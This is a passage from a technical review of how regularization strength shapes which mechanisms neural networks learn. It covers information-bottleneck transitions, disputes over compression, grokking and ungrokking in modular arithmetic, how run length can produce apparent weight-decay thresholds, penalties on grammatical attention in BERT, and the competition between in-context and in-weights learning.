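The hardest test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with about 20% of the labels wrong. Wu and Fischer trained 251 networks at values of β from 1 to 6, and their algorithm predicted nine transitions, the conjectured maximum. Wu (2020), in *Intelligence, physics and information*, reports that learning began at β = 1.048, against a predicted 1.0483. Several other early transitions were close to their predicted values, and the information rose smoothly between 1.21 and 1.61,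 where the algorithm predicted no transition. The algorithm appeared to miss some later transitions. Wu and Fischer suggest that the mismatches arise because the networks minimize an approximation to the true bottleneck objective.

The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks jumped at some transitions, while the information they retained changed only in slope. Accuracy may have looked more abrupt because it depends only on the top-ranked label. Wu and Fischer started every run at β = 100 and then lowered β to its final value, so their results do not show whether the transitions depend on the direction of the sweep.

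### Labels that the input fully determines

The image experiments used noisy labels, which affect the thresholds. In his thesis, Wu found that when 20% of the labels were wrong, networks learned nothing about the difference between 0s and 1s below β = 3.25. With clean labels, each image has exactly one correct class, so image and class are perfectly correlated. The threshold 1/ρ² is then 1 for every class, and the network should start learning all the classes at the same β.

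Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, analysed the case where the image determines the label. The highest achievable I(Y;Z) at first rises with I(X;Z) along a line of slope 1, because every bit that Z keeps about the image can also be a bit about the label. The line ends at a corner where Z contains the whole label, which is at 3.32 bits for ten equally common digits. Beyond the corner, the highest achievable I(Y;Z) stays constant because further details of the image cannot improve the prediction.

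At a point on the line with r bits, the objective is

r − βr = (1 − β) · r

When β is 0.99, this is 0.01r, which is lowest at r = 0. When β is 1.01, it is −0.01r, which is lowest at the corner. The best representation therefore jumps at β = 1 from storing nothing to storing the complete label, and it stays at the corner for every larger finite β. At β = 1 itself, every point on the line ties.

The jump results from a straight trade-off combined with a penalty proportional to the information. Each extra bit adds the same cost and the same benefit, so if one bit is worth keeping, all 3.32 are. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that squaring the information removes the jump. If one instead maximizes

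I(Y;Z) − b · I(X;Z)²

the best point on the line is r = 1/(2b), which moves gradually towards the corner as b falls. The data and the achievable combinations are the same in both cases, so the jump says little about the task itself. Similarly, Ziyin and Ueda removed the jump in deep networks by changing the power in the weight penalty.

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested both objectives on MNIST with clean labels, using a network that passed all its information through two noisy neurons. The usual objective produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, the corner, and no information retained. With the squared penalty, the network grouped the digits into ten clusters at b = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. The predicted jump under the usual objective did occur, but at a β of about 2.2 rather than 1, which they attribute to practical details of the optimization.

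Slight label noise does not restore a gradual trade-off, because the solutions that retain any information remain close to the corner. *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* (2025) treats such jumps to near-complete retention as an instability and proposes an optimization method that makes the representation adapt more gradually.

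### Do ordinary networks compress?

Most networks are trained without a bottleneck term. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, rewards information about the label but does not penalize information about the input. This corresponds to an infinite β, at which all representations that contain the full label are equally good. When they trained their network this way, the two neurons kept about 8 nats (11.5 bits) of information about the image, more than three times what the label requires.

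Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that networks compress their inputs even without an explicit penalty. Two years later, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that information about the target rises during a fitting phase, and information about the input then falls during a longer compression phase. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) still presents this as a general pattern and interprets it as a shift from memorization to abstraction. The claim is about how networks change during training, not about the effect of a stronger penalty.

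Later experiments gave conflicting results. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that Andrew Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in ReLU networks, while Marylou Gabrié and colleagues found that ReLU networks can compress if the input includes details irrelevant to the task. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) concludes that this ambiguity weakens the case for compression as a cause of generalization.

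Part of the disagreement comes from how mutual information is measured. If a network computes continuous activations from continuous inputs without noise, the mutual information between them is infinite. Researchers therefore sort the activations into bins or add smoothing, and the choice of method can determine the result. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) found that the results for one family of image networks depended on the method. With a smoothing method, neither the standard measure nor the paper's own version showed an interpretable bottleneck pattern.

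In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1, which keeps mutual information finite. But with 10,000 test images, their estimates are reliable only for layers of up to about ten neurons. In wider layers, nearly every image can produce a different output pattern, and the estimate levels off at log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, whatever the true value. They conclude that many earlier measurements were unreliable.

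In most of the networks tested, the measured layers ended with at least 25% less information about the input than at their peak. But in the examples shown in detail, the peak came in the first epoch, when the activations were still close to random. Some of the decline may therefore be the loss of that initial randomness rather than a separate phase of learning. Compression also had no consistent relationship with accuracy. Across architectures and datasets, the rank correlation between information kept and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86.

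Nothnagel and Geiger also tested ten weight decay strengths from 0.1 to 2. Stronger decay tended to increase compression on CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset, but the effect was less clear on digits and pictures of clothing. In one type of network trained on digits, stronger decay increased the information kept and lowered accuracy. Ersoy and colleagues' analogy between increasing L2 strength and tightening a bottleneck therefore does not hold for every network. But these networks used batch normalization, so part of the effect may come from a change in the effective learning rate.

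Evidence from language models is more favourable to the compression phase. Conklin and colleagues examined saved copies of the OLMo2 models from different points in pretraining. The models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights first gained information about the text they had to predict, then lost information about their input as the loss levelled off. The 1-billion-weight model completed the first phase, but its information values then oscillated and drifted away from the theoretical limit. Across 47 models from several developers, those with more output information per bit of input information tended to do better on benchmarks (correlation 0.52). The estimates are useful for comparing models but are not true information values. Conklin and colleagues did not vary a regularization penalty, so their results do not show whether regularization strength affects compression.

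### Information kept and computation used

Even an exact measurement of mutual information would not identify a network's mechanism, because mutual information stays the same under any reversible recoding. For example, one layer might store a digit in ordinary binary and another in a scrambled code. Both would contain 3.32 bits, but the next layer would need a different calculation to decode each.

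Two representations can also record different facts and still carry the same amount of information about the input and the label. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove this for cases where the input determines the label. For example, one representation of a digit could record only whether it is odd or even, while another records the exact digit a random 30% of the time and is otherwise blank. Each keeps about 1 bit about both the image and the label, so the bottleneck objective is about the same for both at every β. In the MNIST experiment with three clusters, one run gave 1 and 7 a cluster each and put the other eight digits together. Other runs at the same penalty strength grouped the digits differently, although any division into groups of eight, one and one keeps nearly the same amount of information.

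Those differences would affect the network's answers, but mechanisms can also differ when the answers agree. The Clock and Pizza networks both add correctly modulo 59, so the output of each contains all log₂ 59, or about 5.88, bits of the answer. Every earlier stage that separates the input from the output must also contain those bits, because later stages cannot recover lost information. I(Y;Z) is therefore the same at every such stage in both networks. If I(X;Z) also matches, the information bottleneck objective favors neither algorithm at any β. Weight decay could still distinguish them if they need weights of different sizes.

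Compression can also change a representation without affecting predictions. When Kolchinsky and colleagues added even a weak bottleneck penalty to their MNIST network, the information it stored about the image fell from about 11.5 bits to about 3.3, while the label remained almost perfectly predictable. The activations for each digit contracted from a loose cloud into a tight cluster. This happened as soon as the penalty was above zero, as the menu argument predicts for solutions with equal error. Although the network stored less about the image, its earlier layers may have continued to recognize the digits in the same way.

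A layer may also contain information that the rest of the network does not use. In one of Nothnagel and Geiger's networks, the last hidden layer came to contain almost as much information about the input as the layer before it. They suspected that it was merely recoding the previous layer's output and had become redundant, but note that confirming this would require examining the activations. Ablation would show whether the network's answers depended on either layer.

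## Memorising and generalising circuits in grokking

Weight decay can favour one of two algorithms that carry the same information if they need weights of different sizes. The most closely studied case is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later learns a general method. The two mechanisms give the same answers on the training examples but not on new ones, so the change shows up in test accuracy.

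### The delayed jump in test accuracy

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking in small transformers that learned arithmetic from incomplete tables. One task was modular addition. With a modulus p of 113, for example, 100 + 50 gives 37, and there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. An experimenter can train on some of them and test on the rest.

Training accuracy soon reaches 100%, while test accuracy stays near 1%, the level expected from guessing. Test accuracy remains there for a long time before climbing to nearly 100%. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) found delays from 100 to more than 100,000 training steps, depending on the settings.

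### The trigonometric algorithm

The general method that Nanda and colleagues found in 2023, in a small transformer after grokking, is the Clock algorithm. Once the network has the coordinates of the sum a + b on a circle, it combines them with those of each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is again 2πk/p. The network does this for several values of k at once, adds up the scores and outputs the answer with the highest total.

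In the example, a + b − c is 150 − 37 = 113, which corresponds to a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1 for every k and the network never has to calculate a remainder. A wrong answer can also score very close to 1 for a single k. With p = 113 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, barely below the correct answer. With k = 45, the same wrong answer scores −0.80, so adding the two scores clearly separates it from the correct answer.

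Once Nanda and colleagues knew which values of k the network used, they could follow the circuit through training. They measured how well the parts of the output at those values predicted the answers on their own, and how much worse the network did on its training questions when those parts were removed. Both measures changed gradually while test accuracy was still low, so the generalizing circuit was already growing during the apparent pause. Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, recounts the three phases that Nanda and colleagues distinguished: memorization, circuit formation and cleanup.

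Pracher and colleagues attribute the sudden rise in accuracy to a scoring threshold. The difference between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score grows smoothly, but the network's answer changes only when this difference passes zero. Accuracy jumps if most test questions cross zero at about the same strength of the generalizing circuit.

### Three ingredients

Varma and colleagues attribute the delay in generalization to three conditions. The network can implement both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. The generalizing circuit is more efficient, meaning it needs a smaller parameter norm to produce outputs of a given size. It also develops more slowly.

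Under these conditions, the memorizing circuit fits the training questions first. Training continues because the usual classification loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the correct answers. More confidence requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. As the generalizing circuit develops, the network can reach the same confidence with smaller weights by relying more on that circuit and less on the memorizing one, and test accuracy then rises.

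Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are enough by simulating two lookup tables with adjustable strengths. One table answered every question correctly, and the other only the training questions. Each strength was the product of two numbers, so a table whose strength started near zero grew slowly. With all three conditions in place, the generalizing table started to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then displaced the other, and the total parameter norm fell. When the generalizing table was less efficient, it never grew. When both tables developed equally fast, test performance improved immediately.

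Kataria observed a similar fall in norm in real networks. In all 14 closely tracked runs with an appreciable delay, the weight norm was smaller when the network generalized than when it had just memorized, with a median ratio of 0.42.

### Measuring efficiency

A memorizing circuit has to store more information for almost every new training example, while a generalizing circuit already answers new examples correctly. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that memorization would need larger weights as the training set grew, but generalization would not.

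To test this, they needed networks with only one of the circuits. They trained the memorizing networks on questions with random answers, so there was no rule to learn. For the generalizing networks, they used large training sets and checked that the trigonometric components made up more than 95% of the size of the output. They then varied the dataset size, weight decay and random seed, and compared the parameter norms of networks that gave the correct answer the same score. The memorizing networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the generalizing networks needed about the same norm at every dataset size.

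The results varied widely between seeds, and a few memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that one algorithm can have many circuits of differing efficiency, for instance because networks use different values of k. The method also assumes that memorizing random answers is as efficient as memorizing correct ones.

If memorization needs a smaller parameter norm than generalization on very small datasets, and the norm it needs grows with dataset size, the two circuits must need the same norm at some critical dataset size. Weight decay favours memorization below that size and generalization above it. The critical size should not depend on the weight decay strength λ, because λ multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor.

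### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues used this reasoning to predict the result of their retraining experiments. Networks that had generalized stopped doing so when the training set shrank below a certain size, whatever the strength of weight decay. The researchers call this ungrokking. Networks often forget old skills when they learn new material, but in these experiments the researchers only removed examples.

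The penalty strength λ has no visible effect, even though the penalty decides between two known, competing mechanisms. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a penalty's strength selects the mechanism. Theorem D.4 in the same paper implies that λ makes no difference for circuits with identical training outputs. The experiment is also a better test of which mechanism is favoured than training from scratch, because a network that has already grokked reaches its final accuracy much sooner.

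The result covers only positive values of λ and relies on test accuracy, which could hide modest changes in how much each circuit contributes. But it also held on other arithmetic tasks, and any large effect of λ on the balance between the circuits should have moved the point at which accuracy collapsed.

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits are almost equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues looked for this by training 10 seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended with intermediate test accuracy, which they call semi-grokking. One of these runs reached 83%. Many other runs stayed at an intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

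Those long pauses make it uncertain whether semi-grokking is a stable mixture. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalized completely with more training, as the networks found more efficient generalizing circuits. A network's accuracy may therefore not show which mechanism the penalty ultimately favours, even after millions of epochs.

### Thresholds in the 2026 sweeps

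Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict the ungrokking result, because they report that networks memorize below a certain λ and generalize above it. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained small transformers on half of the addition questions modulo 97. The main sweep covered 13 strengths of weight decay in 210 runs and showed three regimes:

| Weight decay λ | Result |
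|---|---|
| Below about 0.016 | Almost all networks only memorize |
| 0.1 to 2.0 | About 90% to 100% of networks generalize, after 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 and 83 at λ = 2.0 |
| 10 | The network fails, and all its attention heads behave identically |

Verma estimated the lower threshold at 0.0158 (95% confidence interval 0.0109 to 0.0200) by fitting a curve to the share of runs that generalized. Other types of network also had thresholds, up to 0.051 for one without attention.

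Kataria varied more settings at once. The study covered 384 configurations of networks without attention, combining two tasks, three widths, four training-set sizes, four learning rates and four values of λ from 0.1 to 3. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalized within the limit of 150,000 steps. Among those, the number of steps T until generalization roughly followed

T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

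where H is the width, D the fraction of questions used for training and η the learning rate. According to this formula, doubling the training data shortens the wait about as much as increasing λ tenfold.

Kataria also reports a sharp boundary near λ = 1.0. Nearly all networks at or above that strength generalized, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorization is a stable end state below the boundary, so a network that reached it would never generalize, even with more training.

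The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 60 on very similar tasks. Architecture and optimizer settings could account for some of the difference. The thresholds could also depend on training length, because both studies classify a network as non-generalizing if it has not generalized by the end of the run.

### How run length creates a threshold

Suppose the time to generalize follows a power law, t = A/λ^a, and every run stops after T steps. A network generalizes in time only if

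λ > (A/T)^(1/a)

The experimenter then finds a threshold even though every positive λ eventually leads to generalization. If a = 1, doubling the length of the runs halves the threshold. Differences between seeds blur the threshold only slightly. If the times at a given λ vary by about 10% in either direction, the share of successful runs rises from none to all as λ increases by only about 20%.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) avoided most of this problem by allowing longer runs at weaker decay, from 30,000 steps at λ = 1.0 to 250,000 at λ = 0.1. The transformers learned addition and multiplication modulo 97 together, with three seeds at each strength. The table gives the average number of steps before they generalized on addition. If this time is inversely proportional to λ, the last column should be constant.

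| λ | Steps to generalize | λ × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,300 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,100 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,500 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,800 |

All the networks in the table generalized, and as λ falls fivefold from 0.5 to 0.1, the product changes by only about 20%. The runs would have shown a threshold in λ between 0.2 and 0.3 if they had all stopped at 30,000 steps, or between 0.1 and 0.2 if they had all stopped at 60,000. Xu suggests a critical value near 0.3, where grokking changes from slow to fast, but the product does not change abruptly there.

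Verma's numbers fit the same explanation. The times of 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 and 83 at λ = 2.0 correspond to a power law with an exponent of about 0.86. Extrapolated to weaker decay, the power law reaches 10,000 epochs at a λ of about 0.0076. Verma found a threshold of 0.0077 for small transformers in a separate sweep of four arithmetic operations, in which every run lasted 10,000 epochs. The extrapolation is too rough to expect agreement this close, since it uses only two points and addition alone, but a threshold of this size can be explained without a change in the preferred mechanism. In the four-operation sweep, 7 of the 40 runs at λ = 0.003 also generalized, although 0.003 is only about a fifth of the threshold from the main sweep.

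Verma's own appendix derives a threshold that depends on run length. It assumes that the weights have to shrink most of the way to their final size before the run ends, which gives

λ_c = −ln(1 − r) / (ηκT)

where r is the required fraction of the shrinkage and κ is a correction for the optimizer. With r = 0.99 and a κ estimated from one run, the formula predicts 0.0124 for runs of 20,000 epochs. The numerical match is weak support, because r = 0.95 would give 0.0081, and the estimates of κ from two of five seeds put the threshold outside the measured interval. Verma presents it as a consistency check.

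Verma also fitted the times with a formula in which the delay becomes infinite at the threshold, as it would at a true boundary. But the fit assumed the threshold of 0.0158, so it is not independent evidence that a boundary exists. Elsewhere in the appendix, Verma proves that a real switch is possible in principle, by the same argument as in the menu of mechanisms. The switch requires memorization to have both a strictly lower training loss and a larger penalty than generalization. Verma notes that the theorem does not predict the measured threshold.

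The case for a true boundary near λ = 1.0 is weaker still. Many of Kataria's networks generalized at λ = 0.1, including all five seeds of one configuration, after about 13,000 steps on average. Xu's results suggest that the others may have needed more than Kataria's limit of 150,000 steps. Xu's transformers took between about 146,000 and 232,000 steps to learn three tasks at λ = 0.1, and Kataria's limit would have cut off two of the three seeds. The limit probably also made Kataria's power law too shallow. The fit leaves out runs that had not generalized by 150,000 steps, and these were most common at weak decay, so the true time may rise more steeply than λ^(−0.64) as λ falls.

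Run length is therefore the better explanation of the lower threshold, though nobody has ruled out a true threshold at a smaller λ. Making the runs ten times longer would help test this. The threshold should fall roughly tenfold if it comes from run length, but stay where it is if it marks a true change in the preferred mechanism. Another test would be to take networks that have generalized, lower λ below the supposed boundary without changing the data, and see whether they return to memorizing.

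### A theory with an upper limit

The spectral theory of Pracher and colleagues gives a reason to expect an upper limit on λ but not a lower one. In this theory, weight decay always keeps the weights slightly too small for them to fit the training data exactly, so a small error remains even after the network gets every training answer right. That error continues to strengthen the features the task requires.

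Let g be the strength of one such feature. In suitable units, the theory gives its rate of growth after memorization as

dg/dt = 2λ · [q/(g + 2λ) − g]

where q combines the size of the target with how strongly the remaining error reinforces the feature. The first term in the brackets comes from the remaining error, which pushes g up, and the second comes from weight decay, which pulls it down. Since λ multiplies both, halving a small λ roughly halves the speed of the change and doubles the delay.

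The feature stops growing when the two terms balance, at

g* = −λ + √(λ² + q)

When q = 1, the final strength is 0.99 at λ = 0.01, 0.90 at λ = 0.1 and 0.41 at λ = 1. If the network needs a strength of 0.5 to generalize, it will eventually do so at any positive λ below 0.75, but never above 0.75. The delay is long when λ is close to zero. It is also long when λ is just below 0.75, because growth slows as the strength nears a final value only slightly higher than 0.5.

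Pracher and colleagues derived these equations for a single feature in simple networks trained with a squared-error loss. A transformer, which breaks some of the theory's assumptions, showed the same inverse relationship between ηλ and the time to generalize across a 42 by 45 grid of learning rates and decay strengths. This relationship alone does not confirm the mechanism because, as Pracher and colleagues point out, linear models whose features never change can also produce it.

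The upper limit on λ has more direct experimental support. Verma reported failures at λ = 10, and *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) found that small networks generalized at 0.1 and 2.0 but not at 10 or 50. The limit depends on the network. Verma's smallest transformers, with 0.82 million weights, reliably generalized at λ = 1.0, while those with 85 million collapsed at the same strength. Such a collapse is a real effect of λ on what the network can compute, and it is easy to notice because the network can no longer do the task.

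### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues call their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, because some networks grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a weak bias towards the generalizing circuit, and that the speed of the transition depends on both this bias and weight decay. The delay at λ = 0 would then be long but finite. Xu's networks did not generalize at λ = 0 within runs of 50,000 to 250,000 steps, but similar networks needed about 98,000 steps at λ = 0.1, so these runs may have been too short.

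In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits without weight decay, and it still grokked. The network had three layers of weights, which started at eight times the usual size. Test accuracy rose steeply after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about a million. The weight norm increased during training, so a shrinking norm cannot cause every case of grokking.

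Clauw and colleagues also multiplied the initial weights by eight and set weight decay to zero, but they held the weight norm constant throughout training. Their networks generalized on modular addition. A fixed norm is a form of regularization, since it prevents the network from becoming more confident by enlarging all its weights. The experiment therefore shows that grokking can occur without a falling norm, but it doesn't show that grokking can occur without any constraint on the weights.

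These cases are consistent with the claim that weight decay favours efficient circuits, but they mean that networks trained without weight decay may generalize for a different reason from those trained with it.

### Generalization that later fails

Prakash and Martin continued training their digit network for 10 million steps and saw test accuracy fall again while training accuracy stayed perfect, which they call anti-grokking. Unlike in ungrokking, the training set never changed. A transformer trained on modular addition also lost its ability to generalize. Their abstract describes both falls as a return to chance, but the digit network's accuracy fell only to about 50%, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

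In the digit network, a weight decay of 0.01 nearly prevented the fall. Without weight decay, the first layer developed patterns that looked like individual digits, which suggests that the network had begun to store particular examples. Prakash and Martin also randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and looked for unusually large eigenvalues, a sign that a few weights had grown out of proportion. They found none before the fall. Afterwards, the first layer had an average of 7.5 without weight decay and 2 with it.

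Verma found similar failures in transformers that did have weight decay. Verma trained five networks for 20,000 epochs at each decay strength. At the end, all five still generalized with λ = 0.1, four with 0.5, three with 1.0 and four with 2.0. Five networks per strength are too few to establish a trend, and the results don't suggest that stronger decay makes these failures less likely. Neither study identified the circuit behind the wrong answers, so the networks may have returned to memorizing, or the generalizing circuit may have deteriorated without being replaced.

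Late failures make it harder to say which mechanism a given λ selects. A run at weak decay may be too short for the network to generalize, while a very long run can continue until the network has stopped generalizing. The ungrokking curves compare accuracy at convergence, which is based on the assumption that networks settle into a lasting state, but some of these networks apparently do not.

### Effects on the route and on the generalizing circuit

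Weight decay may also change how a network reaches the generalizing solution. Clauw and colleagues studied this with two measures from information theory, redundancy and synergy. Neurons are redundant to the extent that they carry the same information, and synergistic to the extent that they jointly carry information that none of them carries alone. For example, seeing one of two coin tosses doesn't reveal whether they match, but seeing both does.

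The researchers trained small networks on addition modulo 97, grouped the 250 hidden neurons into ten clusters and measured both quantities throughout training. With weight decay at λ = 0.1, synergy rose early, fell while the network was still failing on new questions, and rose again before the network generalized. At λ = 2.0, a single, larger rise in synergy led directly to generalization. Stronger weight decay therefore removed an intermediate stage and shortened the time to generalization.

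It is less clear whether the synergistic neurons caused the generalization. Clauw and colleagues trained those neurons alone, with all the others set to zero, and the reduced networks still learned to generalize. But when weight decay was strong, the excluded neurons did not perform very differently. Clauw and colleagues call the findings preliminary, and their measures do not identify which algorithm the neurons carried out. The result is evidence that λ affects how the network reaches generalization, but it does not show that λ affects the final mechanism.

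Muşat's experiments come closest to showing an effect of λ on the choice between generalizing circuits. Muşat trained a very small transformer on addition modulo 17, representing each number as a point in a plane. In some networks the points formed a circle, and the network used the Pizza algorithm. In others they formed a grid, in which pairs with the same sum clustered together. Muşat trained 100 seeds at each of four weight decay strengths between 0 and 1. The number of networks with circles rose from 0 to 1, 12 and 18 as weight decay increased. Networks with circles also had higher accuracy on unseen questions than those with other arrangements.

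Muşat attributes the circles to weight decay keeping the next layer's weights and biases small. The lines along which that layer's neurons switch on then pass close to the centre of the plane, which favours dividing the plane into slices. This is a plausible way for λ to select a mechanism. The effect is gradual, with a growing minority of seeds forming circles as λ increases. But every run lasted 2,000 epochs, so some of the increase could reflect faster training at stronger decay. Longer runs at weaker decay would show whether more of those networks eventually form circles.

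## Penalties that suppress one mechanism and let another grow

Weight decay penalizes every circuit in a network, so raising its strength λ changes many things at once. A penalty can also target a single known mechanism. If an ability then disappears, it probably depended on that mechanism. If the network gets better at something else, the suppressed mechanism was probably competing with another.

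### Attention between grammatically linked words

Chen and colleagues tested this with their penalty on grammatical attention in BERT. They used a parser to find pairs of grammatically linked words, such as "ugly" and "nests" in "ugly nests". For each pair, the penalty counted the largest attention weight that any head gave from each word to the other.

The researchers trained ordinary BERT models and three altered versions, with three seeds each. They promoted grammatical attention throughout training in one version, suppressed it throughout in another, and suppressed it for only the first 3,000 steps in the third. They then measured the loss on masked words, excluding the penalty, and a grammar score based on 67,000 pairs of sentences, on which guessing would score 0.5. For example, a model should assign a higher probability to "These patients do respect themselves" than to "These patients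 do respect himself".

| Grammatical attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

A loss of 1.77 means the model gave the correct word an average probability of about 17% (geometric mean), compared with 13% for the suppressed models and 9% for the promoted ones. Promotion helped early in training, but it later made the models much worse at predicting words without clearly improving their grammar. The suppressed models never showed the steep rise in grammar scores that ordinary models do, and another 200,000 steps did not repair the damage. Their score stayed above 0.5, so they must have learned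 some grammar in another way.

Studying finished models would have missed this dependence. Across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the grammar score and how closely attention followed grammatical links. However, the penalty may also have affected something closely related to grammatical attention.

Early release lowered loss by only 0.02 at 100,000 steps, and the researchers had chosen step 3,000 for the release because it gave the lowest test loss at that point. By 300,000 steps the benefit had disappeared, but the early-release models' output probabilities still differed from those of ordinary models by more than ordinary models with different seeds differ from each other. A temporary penalty can therefore leave lasting differences that average scores do not show.

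### A competing strategy and the moment of release

When the penalty suppressed grammatical attention, the loss began to fall steeply at around step 6,000, long before the drop that accompanies grammatical attention in ordinary training. For a short time, these models had a lower loss than both the models trained normally and those in which grammatical attention was promoted. Chen and colleagues infer that the suppressed models had developed an alternative strategy that grammatical attention normally suppresses.

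The researchers did not identify what this strategy computes, but they suggest that the models relied on the meaning of distant words instead of local grammar. The suppressed models first got better at predicting a word from long stretches of surrounding text, and only later from shorter ones. Their attention also depended less on how far away a word was. It is unclear whether attention also became more concentrated, because the paper gives higher entropy in the text but lower entropy in a figure caption. Nobody has isolated a circuit for the alternative strategy and disabled it, so the evidence that it is a single mechanism is weak.

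To see whether the original mechanism could recover, Chen and colleagues varied the step at which they set λ to zero. After brief suppression, grammatical attention appeared earlier and more strongly than in ordinary models. When they removed the penalty after the alternative strategy had developed, grammatical attention never rose sharply, though the models' overall quality suffered only moderately. Removing it during the transition to the alternative strategy produced the worst models on every measure of quality. The pattern was the same when every model trained for 50,000 steps after the penalty was removed, so differences in training time without the penalty do not explain it.

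Chen and colleagues conclude that a network cannot go through the grammatical transition after the alternative one. A plausible reason is that once the alternative strategy predicts many words well, grammatical attention would reduce the loss by less, so gradient descent would push less strongly towards it. This resembles hysteresis, because the final state depends on the penalty's history even though λ ends at zero. But the researchers analysed no run beyond 300,000 steps, so they cannot distinguish a permanent block from a very slow recovery.

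They have no detailed explanation for why releasing the penalty during the transition is worst. They suggest that a network is fragile while it is acquiring a new ability, so one bad step can do lasting harm. Another possibility is that the change of objective interrupts the alternative strategy when it has developed enough to interfere with grammatical attention but not enough to replace it. Measuring both strategies after each release would help test this.

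### Suppressing induction heads as well

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied the same kind of penalty to small two-layer GPT-2 models. They penalized grammatical attention in some models and the copying pattern of induction heads in others, using random token sequences repeated twice for the copying penalty. Suppressing grammatical attention lowered grammar scores, while suppressing copying almost eliminated the induction pattern and made the models worse at using earlier text.

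The researchers wanted to know why language models become worse at predicting human reading times partway through training, even as they get better at predicting words. People read improbable words more slowly, so a model's word probabilities can help predict how long a reader will spend on each word. For most of the reading data, these reading-time predictions were most accurate at about the time specialized attention heads formed.

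Suppressing grammatical attention generally improved the fit to reading data at the end of training. Suppressing copying had mixed effects. It worsened the fit on one of the four datasets at both penalty strengths tested, and on another at λ = 0.001 but not at λ = 0.01, so a stronger penalty did not simply increase the effect.

Aoyama and Wilcox also disabled attention heads one at a time in models trained without a penalty. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no reliable link between how specialized a head was and how removing it affected the fit. They suspect that the heads worsen the fit indirectly, by changing what the model learns next. If so, removing a mechanism from a trained network cannot reproduce the effect of preventing it from forming.

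### Learning from the prompt or from memory

The penalties discussed so far require researchers to know the target in advance. Ordinary L2 regularization can also favour one of two competing strategies. A well-studied case is the competition between in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its prompt to work out an answer, and in-weights learning, in which it recalls an association stored in its weights during training.

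In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on tasks that either of two strategies could solve. Each sequence had eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels instead.

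Two tests separated the strategies. In one, the researchers randomly relabeled the characters 0 or 1 in each sequence, so the network could find the answer only in the prompt. In the other, no earlier image in the prompt matched the last one, so the network had to remember the last image's label from training.

Without L2, in-context learning appeared and then faded over millions of steps. Accuracy on the training sequences stayed at 100% and the training loss kept falling, so neither measure revealed that the mechanism behind the network's answers had changed. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. The change is close to a silent swap, although it happened over time at λ = 0, and a suitable test exposed it.

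### L2 strength and placement

As Singh and colleagues increased the L2 penalty λ, in-context learning faded more slowly. At moderate strengths, it did not fade at all within the training runs, and in-weights learning started to fade instead. Above about λ = 0.0001, in-context learning faded again. In-weights learning had replaced it at λ = 0, but did not do so at the strongest penalties, where accuracy on the memory test also stayed near zero. The researchers call these networks over-regularized.

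Singh and colleagues infer that the in-context circuit has a smaller weight norm than the in-weights circuit. The falling loss at λ = 0 suggests that the in-weights circuit fits the training data slightly better. If both inferences are right, the two circuits would have the same total of training loss and weight penalty at some positive λ. The in-weights circuit would have the lower total below that value, and the in-context circuit would have the lower total above it. This differs from grokking on modular arithmetic, where λ had no visible effect on which circuit the network ended up with.

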